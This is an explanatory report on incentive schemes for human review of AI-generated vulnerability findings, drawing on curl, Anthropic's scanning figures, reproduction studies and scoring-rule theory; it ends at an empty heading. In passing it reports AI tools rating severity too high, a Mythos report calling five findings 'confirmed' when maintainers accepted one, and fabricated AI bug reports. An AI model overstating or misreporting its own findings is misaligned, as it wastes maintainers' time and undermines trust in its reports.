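# Incentives for truthful human review of AI-generated security findings

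## AI-generated security findings and the people who check them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do harm, such as reading private data or running code on someone else's machine. Finding one used to take a skilled person a long time. AI systems now read source code and report suspected vulnerabilities by the thousand, but a person still has to decide whether each report is right. Whoever pays for that work sees the reviewer's answer but not the effort behind it, and often cannot check the answer. Economists and computer scientists have studied for decades whether payment can be arranged so that careful, honest answers are the reviewer's best choice, though mostly for other kinds of task.

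A *finding* is an AI-generated claim that a piece of software has a particular vulnerability. The *submitter* sends it in, and an *organiser* pays a person, the *reviewer*, to judge whether it is valid and how severe it is.

### What a finding contains and what a reviewer does

In a serious case from September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic found a flaw in curl, a free program and code library that moves data across the internet and runs in most phones, cars and servers. The researcher used the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, and the curl team confirmed the finding within hours. According to Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, a malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl kept a pointer to a block of memory it had released. Data arriving from the server then landed in that block, and when curl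 followed the old pointer, it ran whatever the server had put there, an error known as a use-after-free. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical because an attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and a particular sequence of memory allocations, and leaves the attacker about 23 bytes to work with.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing widely used software, describes tools that have the model map a codebase, start subagents to scan it, sort through their findings and write reports. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was run on curl in May 2026, subagents read files in parallel, the main session rechecked each candidate against the source, and the search used curl's list of past vulnerabilities to look for variants. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) adds that such tools detect when code contradicts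 its own comments or the specification of the protocol it implements, which older analysers could not do. The reviewer typically receives a long written explanation, a reproducer (a script or input that triggers the fault) and sometimes a proposed patch.

A reviewer starts by running the reproducer. A crash shows that something is wrong, but the finding may still be invalid. The documentation may already warn of the behaviour, attackers may be unable to reach the code, or the attack may require access that would make it pointless. Mythos Preview's report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of investigation, the curl team accepted one. Of the other four, three described limits that curl's documentation already states, and one was an ordinary bug.

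Severity is even harder to judge because it depends on how people deploy the software, and source code shows little of that. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by* compares ratings for 27 published vulnerabilities. The model's rating differed from the later human one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of those. In one case, the model rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage server, as critical, while an outside security firm rated it high and MinIO's maintainers (the people who look after the code) settled on medium. So two human assessors can disagree even when both are presumably doing honest work.

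Reviewers also have to search past reports and recent fixes for duplicates, because an accurate report can be worth nothing to the organiser if the finding is already known. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 of "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

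### A queue that grows faster than people can clear it

Anthropic publishes a count of what its models have found in open-source software and what happened to those findings. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, counting every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. The company calls human triage and review the "rate limiting step". Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led security for the Go programming language, makes a similar point from the perspective of people who receive the reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that the scarce part is now telling which potential issues are real, rather than finding them.

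The queue is also getting longer. Help Net Security reported that by May 2026 the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates. Over roughly the next five months they reviewed another 4,476 while the models added 14,947, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew from about 21,000 to about 31,600. Anthropic has sent 3,225 findings straight to maintainers with no outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

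The 94.2% counts as a true positive any finding that a firm judged to be real. This includes bugs that someone else had already reported and "won't fix" bugs, which are real but which the maintainer will probably leave alone, for example because they fall outside the threats the project tries to defend against. Anthropic counts this way because it relies on the firms' judgment, and maintainers give theirs later, if at all. The company says that firms may have wrongly marked some findings valid or invalid, and it considers the number of patches, which stood at 629, a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

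The reviewed sixth is also unlikely to resemble the rest. Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity, and Echo, a software supply-chain company that analysed the May figures, warned that the firms had probably seen the best candidates. The accuracy of the other five-sixths is unknown. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck questioned the true-positive rate in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), because Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry also counts as withdrawn when an edit to its details gives it a new identifier. Garrity's comparison of severity ratings gives a stronger reason for doubt. Where both ratings existed, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical,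 while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way.

### How the share of valid findings moved at curl

The *base rate* is the share of findings in a batch that are valid. It matters a great deal for how to pay reviewers, and curl's history shows how much it can vary.

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones. But Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, attributed about a fifth of that year's submissions to worthless AI output and judged only about 5% of all submissions to be real vulnerabilities. The worst reports were fabricated. One that Stenberg later analyzed for an audience cited a function, a debugging session and a crash, none of which was real. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

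The maintainers had hoped for fewer reports, but in April Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that volume had doubled from the 2025 rate. He also reported that fabrications had almost stopped and that 15–16% of reports were now confirmed vulnerabilities, about the level before AI. AI tools were improving quickly in those same months, so ending the bounty does not fully explain the improvement in quality. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, and in July it accepted none so that its maintainers could rest. About ten reports arrived daily during one week in October, and Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the project would handle all but the serious ones in public to try to spread the work.

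In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single batch. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities (11.1%), all of low severity.
- 36 were "just bugs".
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the matter backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the very hole it warned about.

The base rate for these 45 findings is 11% if the question is whether they were vulnerabilities, and 91% (41 of 45) if it is whether they pointed to a real fault. Much of what curl classifies as "just a bug" could count as a true positive by Anthropic's definition, so the gap between 11% and 94.2% is partly a difference in what people were asked. The standard also changes over time, and curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. An organiser who wants to pay for correct verdicts must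 first define a correct verdict, or two careful reviewers will answer different questions and one of them will lose money for it.

### Why honest work may not pay

Maintainers such as Stenberg check findings because the software is theirs. An organiser with 30,000 findings in a queue has to hire people who lack that motive, and three facts make the organiser's task harder.

Checking each report sent to curl in 2025 took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece. Better reports have not reduced this work. A reviewer can expose a fabrication by searching for the function it names, but may need days to assess a technically correct account of an obscure bug.

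The organiser also sees only the verdict, and a reviewer can write "valid, medium severity" after a day's work or after a glance at the title. Anthropic's figures illustrate the difficulty, though nothing in them suggests that its firms skipped any work. The firms rejected about one finding in seventeen, but a firm that rejected one in seventeen at random, without opening any files, would have produced the same percentage.

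A patch or an attack eventually shows whether some findings are valid, but if a reviewer rejects a valid finding, the error may never be discovered.

For now, projects rely on trust, and Valsorda doubts that outside researchers can contribute much to triage unless the project already trusts them. A payment scheme would have to partly replace that trust, and three ideas from incentive theory help in judging whether one can.

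A reviewer's *signal* is what they privately conclude after examining a finding. Their *verdict* is what they report, which may be "valid" or "invalid", a severity, or a probability. A scheme has to make it worthwhile both to obtain a good signal and to report it truthfully. A reviewer can do one without the other, either by looking hard and then reporting whatever pays best, or by sincerely reporting a view formed in ten seconds.

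An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each reviewer, in which no reviewer can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose an organiser pays two reviewers whenever their verdicts match. It may be an equilibrium for both to look carefully and report what they see. But it is also an equilibrium for both to answer "valid" to every finding, because their verdicts then always match and neither can do better by changing alone, even though neither has done any work. Economists call such an equilibrium *uninformative* because the verdicts carry no information about the findings.

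*Conditional independence* means that reviewers' errors are unrelated once the true state of the finding is fixed. Two competent reviewers will often agree because both are usually right, and that does not violate the condition. A shared source of error does violate it, such as a sentence in the finding that misleads everyone or an AI assistant that both reviewers consult.

### A running example

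To compare payment schemes, this report assumes two batches of findings, one with 94% valid and the other with 50%. A careful reviewer is right 90% of the time, whether a finding is valid or invalid. Reviewers' errors are conditionally independent. A careful review costs the reviewer $100 in time and effort.

The $100 figure is, if anything, low. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes the vendor Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 in engineers' time to sort at half an hour each, or about $72 an hour. At that wage, curl's three or four people per report would cost roughly $110 to $860.

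The example takes its 94% from Anthropic's dashboard but does not model Anthropic's firms. The dashboard gives the share of findings that reviewers *called* valid, while the example treats 94% as the share that are valid. Reviewers who wrongly reject a tenth of valid findings could not confirm 94.2% of a batch even if every finding in it were valid. So the real firms either wrongly reject a smaller share of valid findings or lean towards "valid" when in doubt.

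Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the chance that a finding is valid after a careful reviewer gets the signal "invalid". If 94% of findings are valid and the reviewer's signal is correct 90% of the time, the signal is "invalid" in 0.94 × 0.10 + 0.06 × 0.90 = 14.8% of cases. Valid findings account for 9.4 of those 14.8 percentage points, so a finding with this signal has a 9.4 / 14.8, or about 64%, chance of being valid.

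| | Base rate 94% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer's signal is correct | 90% | 90% |
| Answering "valid" without looking is correct | 94% | 50% |
| Chance the finding is valid after the signal "valid" | 99.3% | 90% |
| Chance the finding is valid after the signal "invalid" | 63.5% | 10% |

Careful review is much more accurate than guessing when half the findings are valid. But when 94% are valid, a reviewer who marks every finding "valid" is right more often than one who spends $100 on each finding and reports what the review suggested.

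Careful reviews are still useful to the organiser. Out of 1,000 findings, 60 are invalid, and a careful reviewer flags 54 of them, along with 94 valid ones, so a flagged finding has a 63.5% chance of being valid. If a second careful reviewer independently flags it too, that chance falls to 16%. If the second reviewer merely copies the first, it stays at 63.5%, and the organiser has paid for a review that adds no information.

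When 94% of findings are valid, "valid" is still the more likely answer even after a reviewer checks a finding and gets the signal "invalid", so checking never changes the reviewer's best guess. A reviewer who earns a fixed bonus for each correct valid-or-invalid answer would therefore have no reason to open the file, however large the bonus, even if the correct answer were revealed the next morning.

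## When the truth about a finding can be known

Very few findings have a correct answer that is known by the next day. A crash can settle one finding within minutes, an attack may settle another years later, and some questions about findings have no single correct answer. A finding's *ground truth* is the correct answer about it, where one exists and someone can learn it. How much ground truth an organiser can get depends on which question the reviewer was answering.

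### Five questions in one verdict

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, object that public debate uses the word "bug" for very different things. They distinguish a candidate report, which is only a suspicion, from an accepted vulnerability, which the maintainer or security team has confirmed. An exploitable vulnerability also has a credible attack path under an explicit *threat model*, which describes the attackers and attacks the project tries to defend against. A reviewer usually has to judge severity and novelty too, so a verdict of "valid, high" combines five judgments: whether the flaw exists, whether an attacker can reach it, whether it falls within the threat model, how severe it is, and whether it is new.

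A working reproduction proves that a reported flaw exists, provided it triggers that flaw and not a different one. Programs crash for many reasons, so *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) requires an exploit to work on the vulnerable version and fail on a patched one. In *NICE*, Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) package reproductions as tests that anyone can rerun. Their test for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read a server's memory, runs a server, a client and an attacker on three virtual machines. The client sends the server a secret number, the attacker sends the server a malformed request, and the test passes only if the data returned to the attacker contains the secret.

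AI agents can now do much of this work cheaply. Nguyen and colleagues gave an agent the identifiers of 110 known vulnerabilities with public exploits, and it reproduced 60 of them. An attempt took 62 minutes and cost $0.73 on average. The researchers inspected 12 of the successes by hand and found no false ones. People were slower in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which two groups of security researchers each tried to reproduce the same 150 known vulnerabilities. Those that a script could trigger took about 3 hours each, and those that needed manual steps took 5.5 hours, not counting the time to set up the software.

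Whether an attacker can reach the flaw is harder to establish, because code that looks dangerous on its own may be safe in context. Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment by the maintainer of this colour-management library, who added the comment "This can potentially be an overflow" above code that was safe because the program had already checked its input elsewhere. Reports of a "high importance vulnerability" there began arriving within days. To settle the question, someone has to build an attack that starts from input an attacker controls, such as a file or network message. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for the people who sort Chrome's incoming reports, warns of AI-written exploits that call internal functions directly when an attacker normally could not.

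A real attack also shows that a finding was true, but attacks are rare and often come late. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), only 1.3% of 1,061 published vulnerabilities traced to AI-assisted discovery had been exploited. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that, among all vulnerabilities first seen under attack in that half-year, the median delay after disclosure was 80 days. About 30% had been public for more than a year. An organiser cannot hold back a reviewer's pay that long, and the absence of an attack proves little, because attackers may have had easier targets.

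Pesoli and colleagues give a formula for what these answers cost. If generating *N* candidates costs *G*, validating them costs *V*, and a share *p* are valid, each valid finding costs (*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *p*). At the running example's $100 per review, and leaving out the cost of generation, a valid finding costs $106 when 94% of candidates are valid and $200 when half are. If the organiser wants only exploitable findings, and one valid finding in five is exploitable, the $200 rises to $1,000 per exploitable finding, not counting the time spent proving exploitability.

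Each project decides its own threat model. If the documentation covers the case, a reviewer can look up the answer in minutes. Otherwise somebody has to ask the maintainer, who may be slow to reply or may change the policy later.

No experiment settles severity as a whole. Whether a finding is new has a definite answer, but the reviewer may not be able to see it, because projects keep new reports under embargo, a period of secrecy before a fix comes out. In a May 2026 discussion on the oss-security mailing list, archived by Openwall (2026), a participant quoted Red Hat engineer Clemens Lang, whose team was receiving duplicates from independent groups using language models while the original report was still under embargo. The organiser can quickly check for duplicates in private records that an outside reviewer can't see.

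### Why a failed reproduction proves little

Reproducing a flaw shows that it exists, but an attempt can fail just because the reviewer built the wrong version of the program.

The best evidence comes from *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018). Analysts spent 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 publicly reported memory errors in Linux software, or almost ten hours each. They reproduced 54.9% using all the information in the reports and their references, with common-sense defaults for missing details. They then debugged the failures at length, trying unusual configurations and borrowing hints from similar reports, which raised the total to 95.9%. So about 151 of the 166 reports they first failed to reproduce, or nine in ten, described real flaws.

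Missing information caused much of the trouble. More than 87% of the reports left out installation options and configuration, and 26.4% did not explain how to trigger the flaw. Dang and colleagues saw a similar pattern, reproducing 42 of their 150 vulnerabilities directly from the reports and 118 in the end. They never reproduced the other 32, in 22 cases because they could not set up the environment (for example, the vulnerable version was no longer available).

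The running example's arithmetic for a reviewer's signal also shows how much a failed reproduction should lower confidence in a finding. Suppose valid findings reproduce as often as those in Mu and colleagues' study, and invalid findings never do.

| Chance that a finding is valid after reproduction fails | Base rate 94% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After a first attempt (54.9% of valid findings reproduce) | 87.6% | 31.1% |
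| After long debugging (95.9% reproduce) | 39.1% | 3.9% |

When 94% of findings are valid, a reviewer who tries once, fails and writes "invalid" will be wrong seven times in eight. These rates come from older reports written by people. AI-generated findings often include a reproducer, so a first attempt probably succeeds more often, and a failure should be stronger evidence that the finding is invalid, though still not proof. Nguyen and colleagues stopped 34 of their agent's 110 attempts at a 90-minute limit. A later check showed that two of these had already produced valid reproductions, although the agent had not yet reported success.

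### Rejections that nobody looks at again

A wrong "valid" verdict tends to come to light when a maintainer tries to write a patch and finds nothing to fix. After a wrong "invalid" verdict, everyone moves on to the next finding, so the mistake is less likely to be noticed.

In the running example, the careful reviewer wrongly rejects 94 of the 1,000 findings in the 94% batch and wrongly accepts only 6. An organiser who follows up every accepted finding discovers those 6 mistakes among 852 acceptances, an error rate of 0.7%. The reviewer's true error rate is 10%, but nearly all the errors are among the rejections, which the organiser doesn't check. If the organiser docks pay only for discovered mistakes, a reviewer's safest strategy is to reject everything unread. Any payment based on what later proves true has to correct for this selective checking.

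Triage rules can make the problem worse, even when they are reasonable. Under Chromium's guide, staff should not analyse an AI report in detail unless it has a simple reproducer that looks workable or a plausible stack trace, which is a list of the functions running when the program failed. They may close the rest "out of hand". This saves much time when most such reports are fabricated. But staff may also close a report of a real flaw because it has neither, and closing it produces no evidence of the mistake. Another message in the Openwall archive contains the same objection to automated filters: if one removes a genuine report, "the issue does not get fixed".

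Wrong rejections occasionally surface. Mu and colleagues recount how Facebook's engineers ignored a report of a flaw that let people post on anyone's timeline, because the report lacked the details needed to reproduce the flaw. They took it seriously after someone used the flaw to post on the chief executive's timeline. The duplicates that Lang described could reveal wrong rejections less harmfully, since a flaw that several AI tools can find may well be reported again after a rejection. That only helps if the next reviewer examines the new report afresh instead of closing it as a duplicate of the rejected one.

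### Three cases

In Little CMS, a malicious colour profile made the library read a few bytes beyond the end of a buffer. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-41254 in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anyone with such a profile and an affected version can run a test to confirm that the flaw existed. The maintainer agrees that it did, but says that the person who reported it as severe had copied it from a fix already in the code. Calling the report "valid" is therefore correct if it means that the flaw existed, but wrong if it means that the finding was new. The flaw's severity is less clear. The maintainer calls it impossible to exploit but concedes that it made some programs stop with an error, which could matter to someone running a service that processes strangers' images.

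People can disagree about a finding because they disagree about the threat model, as happened with Ray, a framework for running AI workloads. In November 2023 its developer, Anyscale, disclosed five vulnerabilities and fixed four. TechTarget reports that Anyscale called the remaining one a feature. Nobody disputed that it let anyone who could reach Ray's job-submission interface run code on the machine. According to CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the vendor's position is that the documentation says not to use Ray outside a strictly controlled network. The official CVE record is tagged "disputed".

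Many users had put Ray on the open internet anyway. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that attackers used the flaw and that the tag had kept it out of most scanning tools, so many teams did not know they were exposed. Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation. Later versions of Ray offer optional token authentication. A reviewer in 2023 would have agreed with the maintainer by answering "invalid" and predicted the attacks by answering "valid". The attacks showed that the flaw was reachable on exposed servers, but not whether protecting those servers was Ray's job or their owners'.

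Logic flaws are even harder to confirm because they often don't cause a crash. One of the vulnerabilities Nguyen and colleagues used, CVE-2024-45596, leaks a user's credentials through a web cache. To demonstrate such a flaw, a reviewer has to set up a cache, a victim and an attacker, and show that the attacker gets something that belongs to the victim. If nothing leaks, the finding may be wrong, or the cache may be set up differently from the one the submitter had in mind. *RoBin* (2021) makes the same point about flaws that appear only when a program is compiled with particular options, which reports usually omit.

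The figures from Dang and colleagues suggest how much this matters, although they sorted vulnerabilities by how to trigger them, not by whether they were logic flaws. Of the 83 that a script could trigger, 4 never reproduced, compared with 28 of the 67 that needed a payload or steps carried out by hand.

A successful reproduction may not settle whether a finding is valid either. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes a web framework that can run code when it unpacks signed cookies. An attacker who has the signing key can exploit this, and a reviewer who gives the test script a key will see the exploit work. But whether it is fair to assume a stolen key is a question about the threat model, which the reproduction can't answer, much as in the Ray case.

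### How consistently people judge findings

An organiser has to rely on human judgment when neither a reproduction nor a patch settles a question, and several studies have measured how consistent that judgment is.

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public reports from the bug bounty platform HackerOne, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. They sorted the reasons for rejection using reports of information disclosure, the most common type. Some reports described problems that reviewers could not reproduce, while others were out of scope, duplicated earlier reports, described intended behaviour, or were correct but too minor to act on. "Invalid" in these records can therefore be an answer to any of the five questions.

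They also found 259 pairs of reports of the same type with nearly identical text but different outcomes. The submitter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 66. In the other 38, the reputations were equal. The researchers think this suggests that reviewers may be lenient towards people they trust.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. HackerOne raises a submitter's reputation when a report is accepted and lowers it when one is judged spam or not applicable, so people who write better reports will have both higher reputations and better outcomes. Reports with similar text may also describe flaws that are not equivalent. In the study's example, one person reported to Palo Alto Software, and another to Kubernetes, that a site lacked protection against clickjacking, which tricks users into clicking on hidden page elements.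 Palo Alto Software fixed the problem, while Kubernetes declined because nothing sensitive could happen on the page. Both decisions could be correct. The researchers also kept only pairs with different outcomes, so the 259 pairs cannot show how often reviewers disagree.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, directly measured disagreement between raters. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the industry's usual severity scale. A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attack works over a network and whether a user has to do something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, with bands from "none" to "critical". The researchers had 196 people who use CVSS at work each rate four written descriptions of flaws using version 3.1, which was current at the time.

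Raters split about 60 to 40 on whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, for all five vulnerabilities tested. The study's measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.08 on this question. For a malicious script stored on a web page, 58% thought an attack needed some action by the user. That is the official answer, because the victim has to visit the page. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Raters who consulted the official documentation did better, but about 30% had never read it.

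Nine months later, 59 of the raters returned and scored two of the same descriptions again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band. Of the 118 ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, which looks more like noise than a general shift in opinion. Ordinary work may be somewhat steadier. The researchers chose questions that experts had called troublesome, and participants were unpaid. They also worked alone, while more than half said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work. But a typical CVSS rating at work takes only five minutes, so the survey did not require unusually hasty judgments.

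Accuracy is easier to study when the experimenter knows the answers. In a controlled experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill was a greater readiness to call something a vulnerability. An organiser who paid only for correct reports would have rewarded that readiness as well as skill.

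Those developers had to search for flaws, but a reviewer of an AI-generated finding starts with a specific claim about specific code. That should help, since in other code-review research many developers who had missed a vulnerability could find it once someone warned them it was there. Starting with a claim could also make reviewers too ready to agree with a well-written mistake. None of these studies measured how accurately paid reviewers judge AI-generated findings, so the 90% in the running example remains an assumption.

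### Which verdicts an organiser can score

| Question | What settles it | How long it takes | What to score the verdict against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the flaw exist? | A reproduction that stops working once someone patches the flaw | Often hours, longer for poor reports | The truth if it reproduces, otherwise other reviewers |
| Can an attacker reach it? | A complete attack, by a tester or a criminal | Longer than a crash, sometimes years | The truth if an attack appears, otherwise other reviewers |
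| Is it within the threat model? | The maintainer's decision | Minutes if documented, otherwise until the maintainer replies | The decision, or other reviewers until there is one |
| How severe is it? | Written rules, for some parts of the rating | Minutes | The rules where they are clear, otherwise other reviewers |
| Is it new? | Public and private records | Usually quick for whoever holds the records | The truth |

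Whether a reported flaw exists and whether it is new are questions with right answers. So is whether the flaw is reachable, once someone has specified the configuration. Finding these answers may be impractical, and when they are unavailable or late, other reviewers' verdicts serve as a substitute. "Invalid" verdicts will need this substitute most often, unless the organiser pays someone to re-examine a share of them.

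Overall severity has no single right answer, and neither does the threat model where a maintainer and the software's users disagree, as they did over Ray. Comparing reviewers' judgments on these questions can reveal a shared convention, but there is no hidden fact for them to converge on. An organiser can partly avoid this problem by asking narrower questions that will eventually have a right answer, such as whether the maintainer will accept the finding as a vulnerability or which value the CVSS guide gives for the case. A reviewer can answer either question correctly and still think that the maintainer or the guide is wrong.

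## Paying for accuracy once the truth is known

If an organiser eventually learns the truth about every finding, the simplest scheme is to pay a fixed bonus for each correct verdict. But in the batch where 94% of findings are valid, this gives reviewers no reason to examine the findings, because "valid" is more likely to be correct whatever they discover.

The bonus works better when valid and invalid findings are more evenly mixed. At a 50% base rate, reviewing a finding raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 90%, so any bonus above $250 covers the $100 cost of a review. At an 85% base rate, the gain is only five percentage points, and the bonus must exceed $2,000. Once the base rate passes the reviewer's accuracy of 90%, no bonus is large enough to make a review worthwhile.

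The trouble arises partly because the scheme accepts only two answers. A reviewer who is 99% sure a finding is valid and one who is 64% sure both write "valid", although the organiser would want to treat the two findings differently. The organiser can ask for a probability instead, but then needs a payment formula under which reviewers expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe.

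### Proper scoring rules

A *proper scoring rule* calculates a reviewer's payment from the probability they reported and the truth. Whatever the reviewer believes, no other report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

Write *r* for the reported probability that a finding is valid. Two strictly proper rules are in common use:

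- The quadratic or Brier rule pays 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the finding is valid and 1 − *r*² if it is invalid.
- The logarithmic rule pays ln *r* if the finding is valid and ln(1 − *r*) if it is invalid.

The quadratic rule is easy to check. A reviewer who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* expects

1 − *p*(1 − *r*)² − (1 − *p*)*r*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The reviewer's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *p* and otherwise lowers the payment by the square of the difference between *r* and *p*. The reviewer therefore does best by reporting honestly.

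Squaring the error matters because it removes the incentive to exaggerate. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list the absolute error, the distance between report and truth, as another way to measure a bad guess. If an organiser paid 1 minus that distance, a reviewer whose belief was 64% would earn most on average by reporting 100%.

Scores under the logarithmic rule are never positive, so in practice an organiser adds a fixed fee. The scores also have no lower limit, so a reviewer who reports 100% and is wrong loses an infinite amount even with the fee. The quadratic rule is easier to budget for because it keeps every payment between 0 and 1 unit.

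### What a careful look is worth

Under the quadratic rule, an honest reviewer's expected payment is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), so the value of looking is the average reduction in *p*(1 − *p*). In the 94% batch, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.056 before the reviewer looks. It falls to 0.007 after the signal "valid" and rises to 0.232 after the signal "invalid", which leaves the reviewer less certain. The average, weighted by how often each signal occurs, is 0.040, so looking is worth about 0.016 of the payment unit. In the 50% batch, *p*(1 − *p*) falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so looking is worth 0.16.

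At a 94% base rate, the quadratic rule therefore rewards reviewers for examining a finding, but only weakly, while the fixed bonus doesn't reward it at all. To cover a $100 review, the payment unit has to be about $6,200 per finding. A reviewer who reports 94% every time without opening a file would collect over $5,800 of that on average, so most of the money doesn't reward review. The organiser could recover that amount through an entry fee, but then a careful reviewer who was confident and wrong about one finding would owe more than $5,700 for it.

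### Rules designed to reward effort

In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper scoring rule that gives reviewers the strongest incentive to investigate when payments must stay between 0 and a fixed maximum. They were partly motivated by peer grading in their own classes, where standard scoring rules had failed to make students grade carefully. The best rule depends only on the base rate. Expected pay, plotted against the reviewer's belief, forms a V with its lowest point at the base rate, so a reviewer who learns nothing expects to earn the least.

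Under this rule, the reviewer bets on whether a finding is more or less likely to be valid than the average one in the batch, and the organiser pays more for a correct answer when the outcome is the rarer one. In the batch where 94% of findings are valid, a correct "invalid" might pay $2,083 and a correct "valid" $133, with nothing for a wrong answer. Always answering "valid" or always answering "invalid" then earns an average of $125 per finding. A careful reviewer averages $225, and the $100 difference just covers the cost of the extra work.

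| Rule and base rate | Value of looking, as a share of the largest payment | Largest payment that just covers a $100 review | Average pay of a careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus, 94% | 0 | None is enough | – |
| Fixed bonus, 50% | 0.40 | $250 | $225 |
| Quadratic, 94% | 0.016 | $6,194 | $5,944 |
| Quadratic, 50% | 0.16 | $625 | $569 |
| Base-rate bet, 94% | 0.048 | $2,083 | $225 |
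| Base-rate bet, 50% | 0.40 | $250 | $225 |

At 50%, the bet and the fixed bonus pay the same. Under the bet, a lopsided batch costs the organiser no more on average than an even one, but more of the reviewer's pay comes from rare, large prizes.

The organiser needs to know the base rate. If the payments above assume that 94% of findings are valid but only 90% are, a reviewer who rejects everything unread earns $208 per finding, while a careful reviewer earns $195 after the cost of the work. Li and colleagues show that an organiser can estimate the base rate from a sample without weakening the incentive much, and paying more than the minimum leaves some room for error. But a sample of past findings helps only if the next batch resembles it, and at curl the share of confirmed vulnerabilities roughly tripled within a year. The quadratic rule doesn't require this estimate. Li and colleagues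 prove that no other rule that ignores the base rate can beat it by more than a factor of 32 in the worst case, which is a loose guarantee.

When a reviewer answers several questions about a finding, the natural approach of averaging the scores can give little reward for effort. Li and colleagues consider a reviewer who faces ten questions and, by working hard, typically learns the answer to only one. That knowledge counts for a tenth of the pay under averaging, but for all of it if the reviewer may choose, after doing the work, which question to be scored on.

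That result assumes the reviewer either works on everything or on nothing. Real reviewers could stop after one good answer. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) deals with reviewers who choose which questions to work on, and one of its solutions is a threshold rule, which pays only when the reviewer gets enough answers right. Reviewers also choose how long to keep looking. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) points out that all proper rules reward honest reports of the forecaster's beliefs, but they differ in how much they reward gathering more evidence first.

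### When a missed flaw costs more than a false alarm

A false alarm may waste a maintainer's afternoon, while a missed flaw may let an attacker in. If the organiser thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, it should act on any finding with more than a 20% chance of being valid, because at 20% the expected harm is the same whether it acts or not.

Putting the same weights into the reviewer's pay, with four times as much for a correct "valid" as for a correct "invalid", can weaken the incentive to look. The reviewer does best to answer "valid" whenever the probability that the finding is valid exceeds 20%. In the 94% batch, that probability is 64% even after the signal "invalid", so the reviewer always answers "valid" and has no reason to look. In the 50% batch, looking is worth only 0.06 of the larger bonus, compared with 0.40 when the bonuses are equal.

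So the cutoff that best rewards effort can be far from the one that reflects the organiser's costs. The organiser does better to set pay by the base rate and apply the costs only when deciding what to do with the verdicts. In the 94% batch, that means dropping a finding only after two independent rejections, which lower its chance of being valid to 16%, below the cost-based cutoff.

If the organiser wants full probabilities and cares most about precision near its cutoff, it can use Winkler's asymmetric scoring rule. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) applies such a rule to small loans in developing countries, where neighbours estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The designer chooses the probability at which an honest report earns least, which in that paper is the repayment rate at which a loan breaks even.

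### Truth that comes late or only for some verdicts

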